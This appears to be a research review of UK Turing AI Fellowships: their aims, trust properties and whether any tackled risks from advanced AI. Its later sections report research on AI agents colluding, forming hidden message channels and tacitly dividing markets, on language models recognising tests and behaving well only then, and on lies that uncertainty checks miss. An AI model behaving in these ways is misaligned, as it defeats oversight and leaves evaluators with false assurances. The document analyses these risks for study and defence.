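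The day-trip test also showed a trade-off between the user's control and the assistant's performance. About half of the simulated users refused to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant that could change the plan directly bypassed this refusal and outperformed the automated alternatives after 8 interactions, whereas one that only gave advice needed 18. But the user could no longer stop the assistant from making a bad change.

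All of these users were programs that followed the same model of human choice that the assistant used. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when that model is wrong, and they doubt that anyone could build a perfect model of a person. They also note that some biases may lead people to follow bad advice, in which case the right to refuse it would not protect them. An assistant with an accurate model of its user could even exploit the user's biases to weaken their control.

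### Feedback from intensive care

Santos-Rodriguez is concerned with the feedback people can give an AI system beyond yes or no. In ordinary supervised learning, a person labels each example, such as marking a patient as "deteriorating" or "stable", and never finds out how the label affected the system. UKRI described his aim as feedback that can shape an AI system's behaviour and whose effect the people giving it can understand and measure.

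He planned to create tools for this with clinicians in intensive care units across the UK. The clinicians would use richer annotations to adapt decision-support software to their needs, rather than adapt their work to the software. For example, an alarm might keep sounding when nurses turn a patient over. Labelling it a "false alarm" corrects one case, but an annotation that also marks the movement as the cause could correct every similar case.

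Developers could show the nurse what the annotation did by training the model with and without it and comparing the two versions on past patients. The version trained with the annotation might raise 40 fewer false alarms a week but miss a real emergency that the other version caught. The missed emergency matters most for safety, because a well-meant correction can make a model worse in cases the person making it never considered. UKRI's account covers the project's aims, but it is unclear which tools the intensive-care work produced or how clinicians judged them.

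### What "human-centred" means for safety

Noble works on AI for ultrasound and other medical imaging, where clinicians and machines make decisions together. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Professors awarded prestigious UKRI Turing AI World-Leading Fellowships* lists explaining decisions and studying the technology's ethics among her aims. She also planned to use video and sensor data to model how skilled clinicians perform their tasks, and to train models across hospitals that can't share patient data.

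Ramamoorthy wants individual users to be able to teach the machines that assist them. UKRI lists uses including robots that feed people, surgical robots and automated driving in tight spaces. Someone who cannot eat unaided could avoid choking by correcting the feeding robot's pace. But a car that learns its owner's preference for small gaps puts at risk pedestrians and other drivers who had no part in teaching it.

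Benford's fellowship is human-centred in a different sense. He is using his dancing and embracing robots to explore how AI could treat failure as a prompt for improvisation. The University of Nottingham describes the research as embodying AI in ways that connect meaningfully with human bodies. The touring artworks are also meant to make audiences think about AI's role in society. Robots that hug people must be physically safe, but safety is not the purpose of the work.

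Human-centred AI is therefore safer only when it gives people a real chance to prevent harm. Kaski's user can refuse a bad suggestion, and Santos-Rodriguez's clinicians should be able to correct a model that is wrong about their patients, but both must first recognise the error. Stein's charging agent mainly makes a service more convenient. His plan to store personal data locally offers stronger protection.

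### Treatment advice learned from hospital records

Aldo Faisal's mixed award depends on the same ability to recognise an error, in medical treatment, where mistakes can be fatal. The system recommends actions such as starting a drug or changing its dose, and a clinician makes the final decision. It uses reinforcement learning, a method of searching for the sequence of actions with the best long-term result. This suits treatment because a dose given now changes the options available later. According to UKRI, the system would learn from existing hospital data and clinicians' expertise.

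UKRI promised explanations in its description but did not mention a safety test. Testing is difficult because it would be unethical to let an untried system treat patients. Researchers in this field therefore often begin with old records. They look for patients whose doctors did what the system would have recommended, and give extra weight to cases where doctors rarely chose that treatment.

One objection to this kind of evaluation is that very few records may match the system's choices. Suppose the system makes five decisions for each patient, and doctors choose its preferred option half the time at each step. About one record in 32 then matches on all five decisions, or 625 in a database of 20,000. If doctors choose that option only one time in ten, about one record in 100,000 matches, and the database probably contains none. If it contains one, the result depends entirely on whether that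 patient recovered or died. The evaluation is therefore least reliable where the system differs most from current practice, which is also where it could offer the most benefit.

A further objection is that records leave things out. In this invented example, a drug helps both gravely ill and less ill patients:

| | Given the drug | Of whom died | Not given it | Of whom died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
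| Gravely ill | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Less ill | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All patients | 100 | 41 (41%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

Doctors gave the drug mostly to the sickest patients, so it appears to double the death rate. If the records leave out the doctors' bedside judgements of severity, a system trained on them would learn to withhold a helpful drug. An evaluation on the same records would make this mistake look correct. More data would not help, because every new record would have the same gap.

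An explanation might not expose the error either. The system could truthfully report that patients who received the drug died more often. A clinician who knows why those patients received it would see the flaw, but a tired or junior one might find the explanation convincing. Researchers could get safer evidence by running the system silently beside clinicians, examining each disagreement, and then conducting a controlled trial.

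### Simulated markets and very rare events

Michael Wooldridge's award raises the question of when to trust a simulation. An agent-based model imitates a market or supply chain by simulating many decision-makers and their effects on one another. The University of Oxford reported that his team had used such models to study "flash crashes", sudden collapses in financial markets, and would continue that work in the fellowship.

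Three of the research areas listed in *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* concern whether such models can be trusted. Verification means checking that the program does what its designers intended, and validation means checking that the simulated market behaves like a real one. Calibration here means adjusting the model's settings until its output fits real data, not matching a system's confidence to its accuracy. A model can pass these checks on past data and still mislead, because different rules for individual traders can produce the same crash. Two models that fit an old crash equally well may make opposite predictions about whether a new trading rule would prevent the next one.

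Jocelyn Monroe's 2026 project starts from a problem in physics. The University of Oxford Department of Physics lists her as deputy spokesperson of DarkSide-20k, an experiment that aims to detect dark matter directly. Such experiments look for a handful of particle collisions among enormous numbers of ordinary ones. *Daniel Akerib on a Faint Hint of Dark Matter* (Carroll, 2026) discusses a single intriguing event of low statistical significance, recently found by physicists in a different experiment, LUX-ZEPLIN.

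Ordinary measures of accuracy are of little use here. If there are a billion background events and ten real ones, a classifier could find nine of the ten and wrongly flag only one background event in a million. It would still produce about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be right.

Proving that a classifier is better than this takes a lot of data. If it raises no false alarms in n background events, a standard statistical rule puts its true false-alarm rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To show a rate below one in a billion, physicists would need about three billion background events without a false alarm. They also have no confirmed dark matter collisions to train on, so they must rely on simulated ones, and a model may learn quirks of the simulation. UKRI announced the award only in November 2026, so it is too early to judge how Monroe will deal with these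 problems.

### Reasoning, drugs and food

Mirella Lapata's project, "Teaching Machines To Reason Like Humans", aims to give machines a new ability. Its listed research areas are reasoning, modularity, generalisation, and understanding and generating language. Generalisation is related to robustness, since a system that can reason about unfamiliar problems should fail less often on unusual inputs. But a system could reason well and still give users no sign of when an answer is wrong. UKRI credits Lapata with founding a Generative AI Laboratory meant to benefit society and stimulate growth, which is a broader purpose than any trust property.

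Michael Bronstein planned a mathematical framework for machine learning on shapes and networks, and applications to drug and food design with academic and industrial partners. The University of Oxford reported that he hoped, in the longer term, to help develop therapeutic proteins and map little-known active ingredients in food. One idea in this field is to build known symmetries into a model. Rotating a molecule does not change how strongly it binds to a target, so the model f should satisfy f(Rx) = f(x) for every rotation R. Building in this property effectively certifies the network as robust to one kind of change, but researchers usually want the symmetry because the model then needs fewer examples to learn from.

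### Real stakes or general methods

| Fellow | What success means | Partners or intended users | Trust property in the aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | Choices that fit each person | Public, officials, industry | Privacy, fairness, user control |
| Kaski | Better decisions by the user | Researchers and designers | User control |
| Santos-Rodriguez | Models that users can reshape | Clinicians, engineers, other users | Accountability, explainability |
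| Faisal | Better treatment | Hospital clinicians | Explainability |
| Wooldridge | Simulations that match reality | Finance and logistics | Verification and validation |
| Monroe | Finding extremely rare events | Not named | "More trustworthy" AI |
| Lapata | Better reasoning | Not named | None prominent |
| Bronstein | New drugs and food ingredients | Academic and industrial partners | None prominent |

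Projects that include a trust property in their aims do not always measure it. Stein's charging study measured how accurately the agent learned preferences, and Kaski's experiment measured how well users did with advice. Both designs gave users control, but neither study tested whether a real person would notice a bad recommendation. Trust is less prominent in the aims of Bronstein's project, but its predictions face a demanding check outside the model, because a predicted drug must work in the laboratory and then in trials before any patient relies on it.

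The best argument for applied work is that real use can prove it wrong. Intensive-care staff abandon tools that waste their time, whereas simulated users behave as their designers expect. Errors that looked small on a benchmark can also harm patients. Applied work also shows which facts the data leave out, and a general theory of robustness cannot do this.

General work may produce one solution that serves many fields. Kaski's assistant used the same method to plan day trips and manage stock, and UKRI suggested that Faisal's methods could be useful in aerospace and energy. But each transfer also carries over assumptions from the original field. A method that Monroe develops for rare particle collisions might help banks find rare frauds, but fraudsters, unlike particles, change their behaviour to avoid detection.

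Mixed awards could combine the two advantages if researchers test the trust property separately from the main aim. If a trial of Faisal's system measured only survival, it would not show whether the explanations had made clinicians better at rejecting bad advice or merely more willing to follow all of it. Researchers could test this without risk to patients in a simulated ward. They would mix some wrong recommendations with the right ones, show explanations to half of the clinicians, and count how many errors each half caught.

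## Whether any fellowship dealt with risks from advanced AI

None of the first thirty Turing AI Fellowships has a published aim of preventing loss of human control, misaligned goals or catastrophic misuse. The same is true of the six 2026 awards whose aims are clear. Some fellows have worked on these risks, but little evidence connects that work to their fellowships. Others have publicly doubted that AI threatens human survival.

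### What the awards set out to do

The project titles and research areas in *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* repeatedly include robustness and trustworthiness, but never alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Stein lists disaster response, Hurtado lists defence and security, and Nemeth lists cybersecurity, but these are uses of AI rather than dangers from it.

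UKRI came closest to raising such risks in 2020, when its description of Tyukin's project warned of wrong medical diagnoses, incorrect financial advice and crashes of autonomous cars "at scale". Scale is a serious concern, since one faulty update could reach thousands of cars overnight. But these harms come from mistakes that the system's owner would want to correct and could correct, so they are neither loss of control, in which people can't stop or correct a system that acts against their intentions, nor misuse, which requires someone who wants the harm.

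Several awards aim to develop abilities that would make human control of AI more important. Giovanni Montana works on groups of software agents that learn by trial and error, and UKRI expected the research to let autonomous systems learn a wide range of skills "without human intervention". Lapata wants machines that reason like people. Neither project was dangerous at the scale of a university laboratory, but UKRI described no corresponding research on how people would oversee such systems.

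Among the 2026 awards, the one most relevant to catastrophic misuse is probably Jonathan Phillips's, on protein design. A model that helps to design useful proteins might also help someone design harmful ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines one possible safeguard, leaving hazardous data out of a model's training. UKRI mentioned only medicine, biotechnology and environmental sensing when it described Phillips's project. Any of the fourteen awards with unknown aims could also deal with risks from advanced AI, especially the three Global Fellowships.

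### Safety research by the fellows

*Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI*, a policy paper that credits Torr's award, is the clearest case of fellowship-funded work on the dangers of AI. Torr and his co-authors rated 40 language models by how much of each model its developer had made public. They compared the risks and benefits of open and closed models, and argued that developers should keep releasing open models responsibly. They also warned that regulation could damage open development. They discussed misuse, but confined their argument to the near and middle term, which leaves out most of the debate about losing control of far more capable systems.

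Gal has worked on catastrophic misuse much more directly. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper, Gal and others sought to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Developers usually train a model on almost everything they can collect and then train it to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who has the model's weights can remove these refusals with a little more training. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch.

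The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out. That was more than ten times better than existing defences that developers add after training, and the models did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or by a search tool.

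In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues thank several computing providers and the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which supported O'Brien, but no Turing AI Fellowship. Gal's award had probably ended by then. Under the attribution rule used here, the paper is background to Gal's fellowship, not a result of it.

Gal and Torr also co-wrote *Open problems in machine unlearning for AI safety*, about methods for removing chosen knowledge from a trained model. One difficulty is that the same facts about a virus can help both a vaccine designer and an attacker. Another is that a model may combine harmless facts into a harmful answer, which leaves no single dangerous fact to remove.

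Torr has also written about AI systems that act on their own. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), which has Torr among its many co-authors, sets out 18 unsolved problems and more than 200 research questions. In a newer project, Torr, Aaron Rose, Carissa Cullen and others look for signs of collusion between AI agents in the models' internal activity, instead of relying only on the messages the agents exchange. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agent groups, lists the project in its bibliography. It is unclear whether Torr's fellowship helped to fund either project.

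There is less evidence that Weller's fellowship dealt with risks from advanced AI. *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, a paper that credits the fellowship, uses "aligned" to mean having similar internal representations, not having goals that people would approve of.

### Policy work and public disagreement

Gal's most direct contribution is his job at the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), which lists him as its research director. The Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests leading AI systems before their release. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the Institute's subjects include cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. In spring 2026, the Institute reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry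 out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

Torr contributed to the United Nations' consultation on *Governing AI for Humanity*, an interim report on international AI policy. UKRI described the report as a call for "closer alignment" between international norms and how AI is developed and rolled out. "Alignment" here means agreement between law and practice, not the alignment of an AI system's goals. Torr also co-authored *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* that lists an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI among the possible dangers.

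The fellowships may have helped indirectly, since the scheme was meant to keep researchers like Gal and Torr in Britain. This is hard to test, because both were already at Oxford and might have stayed without the awards.

Wooldridge and Lawrence are more sceptical. In *The Road to Conscious Machines* (2020), Wooldridge treated a takeover by superintelligent machines as implausible and gave more attention to problems such as biased algorithms, lost jobs and autonomous weapons. The best reason for this priority is that researchers can observe and measure these harms and check whether a remedy works, which is hard to do for a system that does not exist. But Wooldridge wrote the book before language models could operate computers or complete long tasks, so it is a poor guide to how he would judge the systems of 2026.

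Lawrence attacks the idea of general intelligence. In *The Atomic Human* (2024), he compares "artificial general intelligence" to an "artificial general vehicle". No vehicle is best for every journey, because a bicycle suits a city street and an aeroplane suits an ocean. If intelligence is similar, it makes little sense to imagine a machine that surpasses people at everything and takes over as a result. This is a good argument against treating intelligence as a single scale, but a weaker one against catastrophe. A system could do enormous damage without surpassing people at everything, and great skill at breaking into computer networks might be enough.

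David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher with the opposite view, held a Turing Fellowship from the Alan Turing Institute, not one of the government's Turing AI Fellowships. The University of Cambridge's *Turing Fellows announced* describes his work as focused on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. He argued that countries should prepare to forgo some future AI technologies "for a long time", and said that scientists were approaching a consensus that AI poses an existential risk. Wooldridge's and Lawrence's books are evidence that the consensus was incomplete, at least when they wrote them. Krueger also co-wrote the paper on unlearning with the fellows.

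### Whether timing explains the gap

Of the fifty awards, 27 came before November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in the run-up to the summit, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. The first 25 awards predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers had written about loss of control for years by then, but few systems were capable enough for them to study it in practice, and a funding panel could reasonably have seen it as speculative.

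Timing explains much less about the other 23 awards. UKRI announced three of them in October 2024, eleven months after the summit. They went to Benford's project on artistic robots, Ramamoorthy's on teachable machines and Stefanos Zafeiriou's on AI that can work with any kind of data. Outline applications for the seventeen Pioneer Fellowships were due in October 2025, according to the UK Catalysis Hub's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships*. By then, ministers had been discussing the dangers of advanced AI for two years. The Pioneer Fellowships are unlikely to address those dangers because UKRI excluded people with a background in core AI research.

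The Global Fellowships are a better test, because they were open to people who study AI itself. UKRI wanted the fellows to help ensure that AI is "designed, developed and deployed robustly and transparently". It did not include alignment or human control in the scheme's objectives or in its description of the research it sought, although applicants could have proposed either subject if the work advanced the state of the art.

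### Other public money for advanced-AI safety

UKRI may have left the subject to other programmes. Three of them have considerable budgets:

| Programme | Announced money | Purpose | Known Turing AI Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | Mathematical assurance for AI | None |
| Alignment Project | £27m | Preventing harm from misaligned AI | None |
| Systemic Safety Grants | £8.5m | Protecting society and infrastructure as AI spreads | Torr, Bronstein |

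The sums add up to about £95 million, nearly as much as the £102 million announced for the fellowships since 2020. The comparison is rough, because companies and foreign governments contributed to the Alignment Project and the total may count some of the money twice.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. In one part of the programme, ARIA funded nine teams to develop quantitative safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project aims to make AI safe enough to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. The four Oxford academics leading the work are not Turing AI Fellows. ARIA has since changed the programme's direction in response to rapid progress in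 AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance, which the agency will try out in cybersecurity.

The Alignment Project deals more directly with the dangers that the fellowships leave out. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* lists two questions for applicants: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. The fund began in July 2025 with £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year.

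The fund later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed for the first 60 grants, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of hidden aims. None of the three projects the Institute described in detail involves a Turing AI Fellow, and it is unclear whether any of the other 57 does. The Institute had planned to reopen applications in summer 2026, but now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely that year.

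Two fellows, Torr and Bronstein, received Systemic Safety Grants. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the first phase of the grants at £4 million, to be shared by about 20 projects. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists Torr as one of three leaders of a project on AI agents that operate computers, and Bronstein as one of three leaders of a project on agents that check whether information is true. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* says Torr's project, led by Adel Bibi, is meant to develop rigorous ways to evaluate and certify such agents in changing environments. The project extends the certification of image classifiers to systems that take actions.

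UKRI contributes to the Alignment Project, and EPSRC, the council behind the fellowships, helped to run the assessment for the Systemic Safety Grants. A deliberate division of labour between these programmes and the fellowships is therefore plausible for the 2026 awards, although UKRI did not tell applicants to take alignment research elsewhere. Such a division can't explain the awards of 2019 to 2021, because none of the three programmes existed yet.

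The newer grants also serve a different purpose. A Systemic Safety Grant is worth at most £200,000, one-fifteenth of Torr's fellowship, and the Institute expected results within twelve months. Alignment Project grants are worth up to £1 million, whereas a Global Fellow can receive £4.5 million over five years to build a research group. If UKRI did leave advanced-AI safety to the other funds, it left the subject without this kind of long-term support for individual researchers.

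### How far research on ordinary errors carries over

Some researchers expect work on robustness, uncertainty and interpretability to help with more capable systems too, which would make the fellowships' neglect of advanced AI matter less. *Position* (2025), a paper on groups of language-model agents, describes how one agent's invented claim becomes another's input. Later agents may repeat and reinforce it until the whole group relies on it.

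If ten agents work in sequence, each with a 2% chance of introducing an error, and none corrects the others, the chance of at least one error in the final result is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If each agent had an uncertainty check that caught three-quarters of its own errors, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%. Gal's work on false answers is directly relevant to such errors. Both figures assume that the errors are independent, but agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake.

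Other researchers think that advanced systems pose a separate problem. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) argues this for groups of agents, whose conflicts and collusion depend on incentives and on what each agent knows. Agents may even develop unplanned, hidden ways to exchange messages because their designers rewarded the wrong thing. *Position* cites experiments in which language-model agents, playing competing firms that had to decide how much to produce, divided the market without any explicit agreement. A group of agents may therefore be unsafe even if the underlying model is robust and each agent passes a safety test on its own.

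Deception is harder for the fellowships' methods to handle. Semantic entropy, which Gal's group used to detect false answers, misses errors that a model repeats consistently, so it would also miss a consistent lie.

Systems that behave differently under test would also undermine statistical guarantees. A long run of tests without a failure limits a system's likely failure rate only if the tests resemble real use. If a system can recognise tests and behaves well only during them, passing them puts no limit on how often it fails afterwards. Tyukin's method for catching errors also depends on tests resembling real use. A mathematical certificate holds whether or not the system recognises a test, but to certify an agent that writes programs and sends messages, someone must first define every harmful action in mathematical terms.

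Some evidence supports this worry. The Star lists test recognition among the AI Security Institute's research subjects, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites several studies of related behaviour. One of them, *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the classifier could tell test prompts from prompts typical of real use. The model's internal activity therefore contained information about the difference, but this does not prove that the model used it to deceive anyone.

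The same experiment partly supports the view that existing methods carry over. The researchers found the distinction by looking inside the model, which is the purpose of interpretability research, and Torr and his colleagues hope to detect collusion in a similar way. So interpretability is probably more useful against deception than measures of uncertainty or tests of accuracy, though it is a small part of the fellowships.
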